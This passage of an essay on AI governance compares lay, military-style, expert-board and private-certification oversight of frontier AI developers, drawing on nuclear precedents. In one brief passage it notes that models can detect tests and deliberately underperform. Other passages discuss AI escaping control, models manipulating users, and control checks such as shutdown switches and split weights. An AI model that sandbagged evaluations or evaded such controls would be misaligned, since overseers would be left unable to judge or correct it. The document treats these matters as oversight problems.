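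In Feaver and Kohn's view, the line between civilian and military decisions exists only where civilian leaders choose to draw it, and they can move it. A president or defence secretary is entitled to micromanage an operation. This authority comes from the voters, who can remove a politician but not a general, and it does not depend on civilians making good choices: "They have a right to be wrong."

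The phrase describes what officers owe to civilians whose decisions they think mistaken. Voters can and should still blame a politician for a foolish war. An officer may object strongly in private and should present options that the president will dislike, but she may not hide information, stall or arrange the choices so that only her own preference looks possible.

Feaver and Kohn are therefore suspicious of the phrase "best military advice", which recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have used for their counsel. To a civilian, a single "best" option can sound like a threat, because if the president rejects it and the advice leaks, critics can use it against the president. Professionals also disagree, as in 2006, when some distinguished officers advised President George W. Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it. On this account, the right to be wrong includes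 a right to hear workable options that fit the president's own aims, if only to learn why they would fail.

The lesson applies well to AI. Suppose a developer brings its overseer a safety case for releasing a model but doesn't explain what a three-month delay or a release to fewer users would involve. The overseer has the formal authority to refuse, but the developer has already made much of the decision by leaving out the alternatives.

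The norm is also a heavy burden on the people who have to obey. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judges that he was "right enough in theory" in an influential 1996 article, but he now thinks that in practice the right to be wrong has strained military professionalism. He argues that scholars need to pay more attention to the norms that build trust between civilians and the military. Officers already have strong norms of this kind, so anyone who hopes that AI developers will defer to officials they consider mistaken should expect at least as much strain.

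### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, rejected Huntington's division in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied four wartime leaders, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, and found that they all questioned their commanders constantly and in detail, rather than setting the goals and then leaving the generals alone. According to the International Churchill Society's review of the book, Churchill kept control through "incessant, close questioning of the staffs".

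Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue". According to Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command*, both sides spoke bluntly and often argued, but nobody doubted that the civilian had the final word. The leaders rarely dictated to their commanders. They promoted people who disagreed with them, and asked questions to find out whether a plan made sense and its author was any good.

One of Cohen's reasons for civilian direction is that small operational details can have large political consequences. During the Second World War, Churchill had to consider whether Atlantic convoys should sail two knots faster. Ships in a faster convoy would be safer, but those too slow to keep up would face greater danger. This seemingly technical decision determined which crews would bear the risk and affected the amount of supplies that reached Britain.

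Another reason for civilian direction is that professionals often disagree when the stakes are highest. In the First World War, Clemenceau had to choose between his two senior generals, Ferdinand Foch and Philippe Pétain, who disagreed about how to defend the French line. He could not defer to military expertise because the experts were divided. Cohen adds that the officers who rise to the top in peacetime are sometimes unsuited to war, and that a civilian who never questions them closely will not find out in time.

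Huntington and Cohen disagree about how far a lay superior should get involved in operations. In Huntington's scheme, a politician who asks about convoy speeds intrudes on the officers' field and weakens the bargain that keeps them out of politics. Cohen thinks asking such questions is part of the politician's job. They would also draw opposite lessons from Vietnam. Many American officers concluded that President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had meddled too much by choosing bombing targets. Cohen thinks their worse failure was never questioning the assumptions behind the army's search-and-destroy strategy.

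Neither side has decisive evidence. Cohen chose four leaders who won, but Adolf Hitler also interrogated and overruled his generals, with disastrous results. According to the introduction to Cohen's work in the National Defense University's readings, Cold War presidents sometimes directed operations and sometimes did not, "with inconsistent results". But leaving the generals alone has not worked reliably either. In the same readings, Mara Karlin, a scholar and Pentagon official, argues that civilian control became dangerously weak during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She cites a 2020 survey in which nearly 70 per cent of veterans who had served since 2001 said that civilians who had not been to war should not question those who had.

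The disagreement between Huntington and Cohen would greatly change an AI overseer's daily work. An overseer who followed Huntington would set the aim and the risk tolerance for a new model and leave the design of the tests to the engineers. One who followed Cohen would ask how long the testers had spent trying to defeat the safeguards, which team members opposed the release, and what result would have changed the others' minds.

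Cohen's approach requires civilian leaders to learn a great deal. The leaders he describes studied the details of war until they could ask "intelligent, hard, and uncomfortable questions". Churchill had trained as an army officer and twice run the navy as a minister, so he was not a typical layman. His example supports civilian direction, but it offers little support for direction by officials who don't intend to learn the subject.

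### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the Second World War, Congress had to decide who should control atomic energy. An early bill would have allowed serving military officers to hold the leading posts, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed in August 1946, gave control to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

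Five commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, ran the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. It could make atomic weapons only as far as the president had expressly directed, and he had to renew that direction at least once a year. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore required an elected politician to reconsider regularly how many bombs the country should build.

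Most of the first commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission were laymen. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run a large public power company. Lewis Strauss was a financier, Sumner Pike a businessman and William Waymack a newspaper editor. Only Robert Bacher was a physicist. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to give scientific and technical advice, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its first chairman. The committee could not bind the Commission or the president, and Truman went against its advice when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

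Outside organisations did most of the practical work under contract. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford. A separate committee of military officers could take its objections as far as the president. In Congress, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the programme, and the Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

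This closely matches the arrangement in the argument from accountability, with officials directing, scientists advising and contractors operating. It lasted for almost three decades, which suggests that lay officials can at least preside over highly technical work. But accountability to the public was weaker than the design implies, because secrecy prevented voters from judging most of what the Commission did. They had to rely on the 18 members of the Joint Committee, who were legally independent of the experts but came to share their enthusiasm and became some of the strongest promoters of nuclear power in Washington.

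### The Gladstone report

The closest AI equivalent to this pattern comes from Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI's national security risks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the American government could back a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at leading laboratories, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers.

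Harris and Harris want the project's leaders to be responsible to elected representatives, as military commanders are to civilian leaders. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run it from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the integrity of the chain of command. Private laboratories would do the technical work in partnership with the government.

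The most practical recommendation is that overseers should speak "directly and constantly" to the project's researchers, so that they do not hear everything through its managers. According to Harris and Harris, some laboratories use their policy teams to filter what officials learn, and dozens of people on both sides have complained about it privately. They also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. Their evidence is mostly anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common the filtering is, but speaking directly to researchers takes little effort and would help a lay overseer even if filtering were rare. The leaders Cohen describes likewise sought opinions from people other than their senior commanders.

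Harris and Harris take some of their ideas from the control of nuclear weapons. They point out that the president does not always have to give the order to use these weapons, because in some circumstances commanders have authority delegated in advance, subject to other checks. A superintelligence project would similarly have to decide which choices a small group could make immediately and which must go to someone with greater democratic accountability. They also consider requiring several people to approve major decisions independently, but do not specify how many people or which decisions would count as major.

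Harris and Harris also do not think that accountability is sufficient. Signs that an AI system is escaping control may be ambiguous, and leaders in a race with China would be tempted to dismiss them or settle for a superficial fix. They therefore call for "technically informed leaders", and for at least one full-time official with deep technical expertise and some authority over development across the whole project. This is still a civilian scheme, but it depends less on lay judgment than the comparison with the military suggests.

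### An Intelsat for AGI

An American project answers to only a small part of the people affected, which is a problem if everyone who bears a risk should have some say in it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to give more of them a say. He presents the paper as tentative and unfinished, and models the project on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to operate communications satellites together.

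The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later. Each country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors. Companies could invest but not vote. Members would agree to get the project's permission before training any model outside it that uses more than a set amount of computing power.

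Votes would follow investment: the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These decisions include which laboratory to hire, when to deploy a model and what limits to place on the values that developers train into it. Starting a particular training run is not listed among them, but runs would have to follow a safety policy approved by a two-thirds vote.

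One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would build the models under contract. The board would consist of government representatives, who would not need to be experts. But if they disagreed about whether the project had reached AGI, a technical question with political consequences, an expert committee would decide.

MacAskill admits that his group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything. He also worries that an international body would be slow and bureaucratic. His project depends on holding a monopoly long enough to slow down at dangerous moments, and Intelsat's history suggests that rivals might end that monopoly too soon. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how Intelsat faced growing competition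 from national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, before becoming a private company in 2001.

### Why developers are not officers

Huntington's bargain relies on features of military life that AI companies lack. Officers swear an oath, the state employs, promotes and dismisses them, and disobeying a lawful order is a crime. Huntington considered obedience essential to military professionalism, but an engineer can be professional and still refuse to work on a government project or leave for a competitor.

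Most frontier developers are private companies with investors to satisfy, and they may lobby, sue and publicly criticise the president without being insubordinate. An officer's position obliges her to carry out lawful orders even when she thinks they are foolish, whereas a company's duty is to obey the law. Officials therefore have a right to be wrong about a company's models only where a statute gives them power over them. When Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's letter, it was responding to a legal requirement and had no professional duty to defer to Lutnick's judgment.

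The cultural difference between the military and technology companies could help an overseer as well as hinder one. *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, a War on the Rocks essay by the political scientist Risa Brooks, observes that junior people in the military rarely challenge their superiors, while people in technology companies do so much more readily. Engineers may be less willing than officers to follow an order they dislike, but more willing to tell an overseer that their managers are wrong. The Gladstone report's demand for direct contact with researchers is therefore more promising than a similar rule might be in an army.

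Brooks also expects AI to make civilian oversight of the armed forces harder. Officers could hide behind a system that civilians do not understand, and she thinks political appointees will need technical training to oversee them effectively. This is compatible with Feaver's view, because a person can have the right to direct work before she is able to direct it well. But the military example, which is the best case for lay authority, may become less encouraging as soldiers adopt AI.

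The Atomic Energy Commission is a better comparison than the army in one respect, since private organisations ran its plants and laboratories. But the government owned the plants and the nuclear material, and the contractors had no rival programme to return to. AI developers work mostly with private money. Harris and Harris report that the largest data-centre companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They doubt that the government could pay for the whole project and suggest giving investors a share of the returns. Those investors would then have a reason to press for faster development and earlier sales, and much more opportunity to do so than the contractors of 1946 had.

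### When the overseer becomes too powerful

An official who directed the most capable AI in the world might become dangerously powerful. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, without having been appointed with that responsibility in mind. Elections are a poor safeguard if the official can use the system to deceive voters or get around the courts, so holding an accountable office may not keep the official accountable. Their report says the worry applies equally to a company's chief executive, so it does not show that officials should leave the work to developers.

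The report proposes putting checks in place before anyone needs them. Besides independent sign-offs, the project would test people in the chain of command for signs of duress or foreign influence, and have a way to remove anyone who seemed compromised. If a model became persuasive enough to manipulate its users, no member of the team could consult it alone. The project would also need to be able to halt development if oversight was failing.

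Some of these checks would be difficult to copy from nuclear weapons. An officer at a missile base has very few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, so codes and keys can control them. But people can ask a general-purpose AI system for almost anything, and Harris and Harris leave open how to verify the instructions it receives. Secrecy is a further problem because it keeps the group in charge small and leaves few outsiders able to notice abuse. The report even recommends funding that does not expire each year, which would protect the work from budget disputes. It concedes that Congress would lose some of its power over the project, and annual funding is one of the few controls that elected representatives know how to use.

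MacAskill relies more on dividing power between countries. The limits on a model's values should keep it from being loyal to any one country or person. If the engineering proves possible, the project would encrypt its models and divide the weights among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

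Forethought's voting rules may protect the smaller members less than they seem to. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares, which would carry no votes. If they bought all of them and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or just over two-thirds. The only voting rule stopping the United States from making major decisions alone would then be the requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out. Without it, the smaller founders would have to depend on their switches, which could only stop the project.

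## The case for boards of technical experts

Suppose a developer asks an overseer to approve a new model and submits a safety case arguing that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, because it did badly when testers asked it for help. An overseer without technical expertise can check that the argument is clear and that the conclusion follows from the evidence, but she may not know that models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use and deliberately underperform, or that a more skilful tester might have got much better answers.

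One response is to give the authority to a board of technical experts who don't work for the developer. Elected officials would create the board and choose its members, so it would still owe its existence to the public, but the officials would not do its work. Hastings-Woodhouse has designed such a board in some detail.

An official could instead keep the decision and hire expert advisers. This works well enough while the advisers agree with the developer. When they disagree, the official has to choose between technical arguments she cannot follow, and she may side with whoever sounds more confident. She then has formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but the expert who persuades her has real authority. If experts vote on safety themselves, they have both kinds of authority. They also need to be independent of the developer, whose engineers may understand the model better than anyone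 but often have careers and shares that depend on finishing it.

### The board's powers and votes

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes how to make an American government AGI project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should run one. An act of Congress would give the board two main powers. It could approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power, and it could approve or forbid particular research uses of a model inside the project. Engineers could do small training runs, such as those to test settings or find bugs, without the board's approval.

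She doesn't say how far apart the levels of computing power should be. For a related purpose, deciding when technical teams must report to their leaders, she points to the companies' own policies. These required new tests whenever "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic or sixfold at Google DeepMind. The choice of factor would greatly affect how often the board votes. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, a board that voted at every doubling would vote six times, while one that voted at every sixfold increase would vote twice.

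Within the development of a single model, she suggests four checkpoints:

1. before pre-training, once the plans for the run are final;
2. after pre-training and before post-training;
3. before internal deployment, when the board could allow some uses and refuse others;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

She does not include public release, though she presents the list as a set of possibilities. The omission fits her view that a powerful model could cause a catastrophe while still inside the project, or even during training.

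The project would need a supermajority of the board to pass a checkpoint, but not to make easily reversed decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the board or the supermajority. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes, so any two members could hold up a model. This makes sense if a mistaken refusal only causes a delay and a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. But the effects of a delay can also be hard to undo if a hostile country gets ahead in the meantime. She would therefore have a separate body track other countries' progress, so that the people building the models couldn't exaggerate it to justify hurrying.

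The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on the site, and could require technical teams to report to it. An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules. At every checkpoint, a risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe. The board would approve the plan for using AI systems as researchers, including limits on their authority. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much these systems may speed up the work, because research that went 30 times faster might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

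She confines the board to technical safety partly to stop a small group from becoming too powerful. After a halt, for example, other officials would decide whether to negotiate with China, though she admits that the boundary is not sharp.

### Precedents from nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Hastings-Woodhouse compares her board with three American bodies, which differ in who sits on them and in whether anyone has to obey them.

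The Interim Committee of 1945 is the weakest precedent. Four physicists advised it. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, an official history, its full members also included the engineer Vannevar Bush, the chemist James Conant and the physicist Karl Compton. The Nuclear Museum counts eight members, almost all civilians, who met eight times from May 1945. The notes of one July meeting list only four members as present, three of whom were Bush, Conant and Compton (Interim Committee, 1945). The committee therefore had technical knowledge, but it could only advise, and its scientists had helped to lead the wartime research whose results they were discussing.

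A further weakness was that officials heard from many scientists mainly through a few prominent experts. The committee's scientific panel, consisting of Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, was supposed to link the policymakers with the project's researchers. At a meeting on 31 May, Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to Japan before using it on a target. Others objected that the bomb might fail to explode, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. A group of scientists led by James Franck then wrote a report in favour of a demonstration in an uninhabited place. The panel disagreed, and on 21 June the committee sided with the panel. Relying on so few experts was a weakness whether or not the panel was right about the bomb.

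The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a better model for choosing members. Congress authorised it in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the Department of Energy was protecting workers and the public at its nuclear weapons sites (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The secretary of energy both operates and regulates these sites, so Congress wanted someone independent to check them.

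The statute governing the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) requires its five members to be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety. They may not work for the Department of Energy or its contractors, or have significant financial relationships with them. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose members, and the Senate confirms the appointments. The board can station inspectors at the department's defense nuclear sites, summon witnesses and impose binding reporting requirements on the secretary of energy.

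The secretary is free to reject the Safety Board's recommendations, but the procedure makes doing so embarrassing. If the board reaffirms a recommendation he has rejected, he must make a final decision, publish his reasons and report to Congress. If the danger is severe or imminent, the president decides. The law also bars the board from delaying the construction of a new facility, even if its experts think the design is unsafe.

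Even the duty to share information has proved weak. The statute promises the Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access", but lets the secretary refuse information to people who lack a security clearance or do not need the information for their duties. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the Safety Board's chair complained to Congress in the summer of 2026. The department had denied the board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases. An AI board would face the same problem if a developer could decide what the board needed to know. Expertise would probably help the board notice what was missing, since only someone who understands the work knows which schedules and databases should exist.

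The Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to having the authority that Hastings-Woodhouse wants. Its five commissioners make binding rules for reactors and have the final say in disputes over licences. The president and Senate appoint them much as they appoint the Safety Board's members, but she notes that the law creating the commission requires no particular qualification.

| Body | Members | Must members be experts? | Force of its decisions | Staff |
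|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee, 1945 | Eight officials, scientists and advisers | No, though three were | Advice to the president | A separate panel of four physicists |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Up to five | Yes, by law | Reporting requirements bind; safety recommendations do not | About 120 requested for 2027 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Five | No | Binding rules and licences | About 2,600 requested for 2027 |
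| Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board | Not specified | Yes | Binding approval or refusal at checkpoints | Not specified; separate audit and risk teams |

Congress required expertise of the members of the Safety Board, which can only make recommendations, but not of the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse licenses. Hastings-Woodhouse would combine the board's expert membership with the commission's power, which none of her precedents did. The commission also suggests an alternative to her design. Its members need not be experts because they have a large expert staff of their own. Such a staff works for the overseer rather than the developer, so it meets part of the demand for independent expertise without giving experts the final vote.

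### Finding and keeping the experts

The United States has trained nuclear engineers for decades, but it has not kept all five seats on its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) filled. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that the board has not had all its members since before the Covid-19 pandemic. In January 2025 it fell to two members, one short of a quorum.

The law allows a chair without a quorum to issue recommendations for up to a year if another member agrees. But Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the acting chair, Thomas Summers, left in October 2025 at the end of his second term. Patricia Lee was then the only member, so the Safety Board could no longer use this provision. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that the board continued some of its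 work, including its evaluation of a plutonium facility at Los Alamos.

The main difficulty seems to have been political. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, says the seats are hard to fill because each member needs a presidential nomination and Senate consent. Safety Board officials also worried that the department would take their technical letters less seriously without a full board. Hastings-Woodhouse would appoint her board's members in a similar way, so it could have the same trouble.

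When the Safety Board lacks members, the department carries on with less supervision, so a secretary who dislikes supervision gains from the vacancies. By contrast, a project that needed approval from a board of technical experts would have to stop at its next checkpoint if the board could not vote. A president who wanted the project to continue would therefore have a strong reason to fill the seats, but also a reason to choose people who would approve it. Congress might also be tempted to let the project proceed whenever the board failed to vote in time, and vacancies would then weaken supervision again.

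A board also needs staff to read code, repeat tests and interview engineers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) asked Congress for $892.3 million and the equivalent of 2,606 full-time employees for the 2027 fiscal year. The Safety Board is much smaller. ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026) reports a request for 120 staff for the same year, after Congress provided $42 million for 2026. The Safety Board oversees about 100 facilities, whereas an AI board might have only one project to watch, so the AI board could perhaps manage with a staff closer in size to the Safety Board's than to the commission's.

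Government bodies that test AI models have started at about the smaller size or below it. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for a staff of about 140, including lawyers and economists as well as technical specialists. In the same year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that later became the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), less than a quarter of the Safety Board's recent budget.

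Britain has been more generous, committing £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its AI Security Institute. The institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year. That is very high for the British civil service, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The institute's hiring suggests that some experts will accept lower pay for public work, but it doesn't show that they will stay for a whole career or that several countries could hire enough of them at once.

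Keeping experts can be harder than finding them, and even an established regulator can lose much of its knowledge quickly while its legal powers stay the same. Bradley Crowell, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Those who left included many senior executives and specialists. The administration wants more reactors, but its budget request would cut the commission's funding by about 8 per cent. Portuondo's *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that members of Congress had also worried that the commission was losing its independence.

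### Who counts as an expert in AI risk

Choosing experts is easier in a field that agrees on what an expert should know. Nuclear engineers can study accidents and decades of operating records, but nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that published machine learning researchers tend to give lower estimates of the risk than people who work directly on AI safety, and to expect very advanced AI to arrive later. Researchers at the leading companies expect it sooner than academics do.

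She warns that a long list of machine learning publications doesn't prove someone can judge these risks. In a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She would choose members for their understanding of how people might lose control of AI or seriously misuse it. She suggests recruiting from CAISI, independent research groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and the people who test military technology for the Defense Department.

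Choosing members this way seems sensible, but it could also decide many of the board's votes in advance. The same survey found that people who knew the concepts were more likely to be worried. They may have become worried because they understood the arguments, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to study them. A board chosen for this knowledge would be better informed than the rest of the field if the first explanation is right, but mainly more pessimistic if the second is. The survey doesn't show which is right, and a developer whose model the board had rejected would have a reason to argue for the second.

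Balancing the membership would be of limited help. The law allows no more than three of the Safety Board's five members to come from one political party, but party membership is a poor guide to how dangerous someone thinks AI is. A president could deliberately appoint both optimists and pessimists, but if approval required four of the five votes, two determined pessimists could block every model. The choice of those two members might then matter more than the safety cases the board reviewed.

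A defender of expert boards can reply that members who disagree about the future of AI can still agree about the evidence in front of them. Two researchers might differ widely over the chance of human extinction but both see that a team tested a model for too short a time, or used a method that the model could detect. Many safety cases will probably fail for ordinary reasons like these. The reply is weaker when the evidence is good but incomplete, because members must then rely on their general views about how likely a hidden danger is.

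Experts can also work together badly even when they agree about the science. GAO reports that earlier reviews found "divisive and dysfunctional relationships" among the Safety Board's members, which had damaged its planning and effectiveness. GAO checked 41 recommendations from several reviewers and found that the Safety Board had since fully addressed 36 of them.

Mistakes in the first appointments could last a long time. Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that new AI institutions are difficult to change once established, and that their composition can limit later policy. The first members of an AI safety board would probably decide which tests count as good evidence and hire the staff who apply them. Later members could revise those choices, but by then developers would have built their safety cases around them.

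### Ties to the developers

Most people who understand frontier models learned about them by building them. Paul Christiano led safety research at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR developed, and served on Anthropic's trust, which he left to lead safety work at the American government's AI institute. His career shows why governments want to hire such experts, and also how closely they may be tied to the companies they judge.

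Independent groups also have ties to AI developers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to do this work, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel, even if it reports honestly. A board member who hopes to join an AI company later has a similar reason. These ties can affect the judgment of people who aren't corrupt, because they can find a former or future colleague's argument more convincing than a stranger would.

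The Safety Board's statute deals with part of the problem by forbidding significant financial relationships with the department or its contractors during a member's term. A similar rule for AI would require members to sell any shares in a developer, which could be very expensive for someone who had joined a successful company early. The statute does not stop members from working for a contractor afterwards, though general federal ethics law restricts some of what former officials may do. An AI board could require members to wait several years before working for a developer. A long wait would reassure the public but discourage the younger researchers who often know the newest methods best.

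A government monopoly on AGI would change these incentives without removing them. Board members could no longer return to a rival company building frontier models, because none would exist. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project may have drafted many or even most of the companies' employees, so board members would be judging the work of former colleagues. As she suggests, specialists in testing aircraft or weapons could be more independent, but they would have to learn about AI first. A mixed board might work best, with some members who know how developers build models and others who have no personal ties to those developers.

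### The right to weigh risks for the public

The objection that expertise gives nobody a right to decide for others applies directly to an expert board. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) made a similar point about themselves in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, telling the government that as scientists they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. Yet in the same report they wrote that they could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the bomb. Officials had asked them to address the question, but their answer shows how easily a technical adviser ends up answering a moral question.

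Hastings-Woodhouse's board would face questions about its mandate from the beginning, because she asks it to set the acceptable level of risk for the project's models. One reply is that the board would have a mandate because Congress would create it and elected politicians would choose its members. Central bankers have comparable authority over interest rates, even though their decisions can put people out of work. This reasonably defends giving experts some power, but Congress usually sets such bodies' goals. A board that chose its own risk tolerance would have much more freedom than one that applied a limit set by politicians.

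A better reply divides the work between the two groups. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific body, that distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessment describes how large a risk is, while management involves value judgments about whether to accept it. The report did not recommend giving the two tasks to separate staff, because they might communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate them by having the risk monitoring team make the estimates. Congress could go further and set the risk limit itself, leaving the board to decide whether a safety case shows that a model meets it.

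If Congress set a numerical limit on risk, elected officials would make the value judgment, as the argument from accountability requires, but the limit would only work if experts could measure the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there are no well-established methods for doing this for AI catastrophes, and that forecasters and specialists disagree enormously. Suppose the limit were one in 10,000, and one board member put the risk from a model at one in 100 while another put it at one in 100,000. They would vote in opposite ways although both accepted the limit, and the public would have no good way to tell which of them was right.

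## The case for leaving decisions with developers under outside checks

If experts who accept the same risk limit can still disagree a thousandfold about a model's risk, it may seem best to leave the decision with its developers. On this view, developers decide what to train and when to release it. Outsiders examine the work, certify it if it meets a standard and publish their findings, but they do not approve each step or order a halt.

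### Knowledge that is hard to pass upward

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in 1945. He wrote that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that nobody can collect it all and send it to a planner before it goes out of date. An engineer in an AI laboratory may know that a model did badly on one test because it ran out of time, or that a safeguard works well in English but fails in other languages. The board will probably see only a score in a summary.

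Knowledge about frontier models also goes out of date quickly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) points out that developers update their models almost weekly and legal definitions soon fall behind. Many laws and bills applied only to models above a threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used in training. Developers then found they could greatly improve a model after pre-training by teaching it to reason at length. Ball says many older thresholds would have missed these reasoning models, although they were plainly at the frontier. He would therefore regulate companies rather than individual models.

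Taking decisions away from developers could also leave everyone less well informed. In Aghion and Tirole's work on authority, an agent who expects the principal to overrule her has less reason to investigate the options. But a principal who delegates to encourage the agent's initiative loses control, and that loss matters more when the two want different things.

The argument that developers know their models best applies much better to some decisions than to others. An engineer who has watched a model for months probably knows best how to test it, but that knowledge doesn't give her the right to accept a risk on the public's behalf.

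Ball also doubts that a central regulator would do better. Regulators of complicated technologies find it hard not to defer to the companies they regulate, and he expects other groups to pressure them too. Lawyers, doctors and teachers might lobby for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's work. He also points to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which lacked adequate funding and relied on outdated computer systems even though both parties supported restricting exports of AI chips.

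### Ball's framework for private governance

Ball's alternative is to let private organisations do most of the regulating, under a government licence. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission and authorises it to license private bodies that set safety and security standards for AI. In a federal version, its members might include the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with people whom Congress and the president appoint.
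2. An organisation applies for a licence. The commission checks that it has the technical ability to do the work it proposes and is independent of the industry.
3. Each developer decides whether to join, and which body to join. The body publishes its standards and audits its members once a year.
4. A developer that meets the standards receives a certificate and a "safe harbour", which is protection from certain lawsuits.
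5. A private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks its standards. The commission periodically audits the private bodies, and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring its members' breaches.

The safe harbour is the main reason for developers to join. It protects them from tort claims, in which an injured person seeks compensation for a wrongful act, when someone else's misuse of a model caused the injury. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could not sue its developer over the misuse. Ball compares this with the telephone system, whose operators are not liable when a customer commits fraud by phone.

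The protection would not apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as theft of money by a model that escaped from an internal test. California's SB 813 offered developers a similar bargain.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, so that they try different methods and keep their costs down. Developers might then all choose the most lenient one. To address this, he proposes that when the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that body had certified loses its protection, including those that have done nothing wrong.

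Suppose that joining a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, and that losing the safe harbour would cost it $1 billion. Joining then loses money on average if it raises the yearly chance of losing the safe harbour by more than 2 percentage points. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid bodies that certify careless ones, if they can identify those bodies.

The same rule may make the commission reluctant to revoke a licence. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and expects the commission to save it for serious misconduct. But if one body certified all the largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might tolerate a good deal of negligence before doing that.

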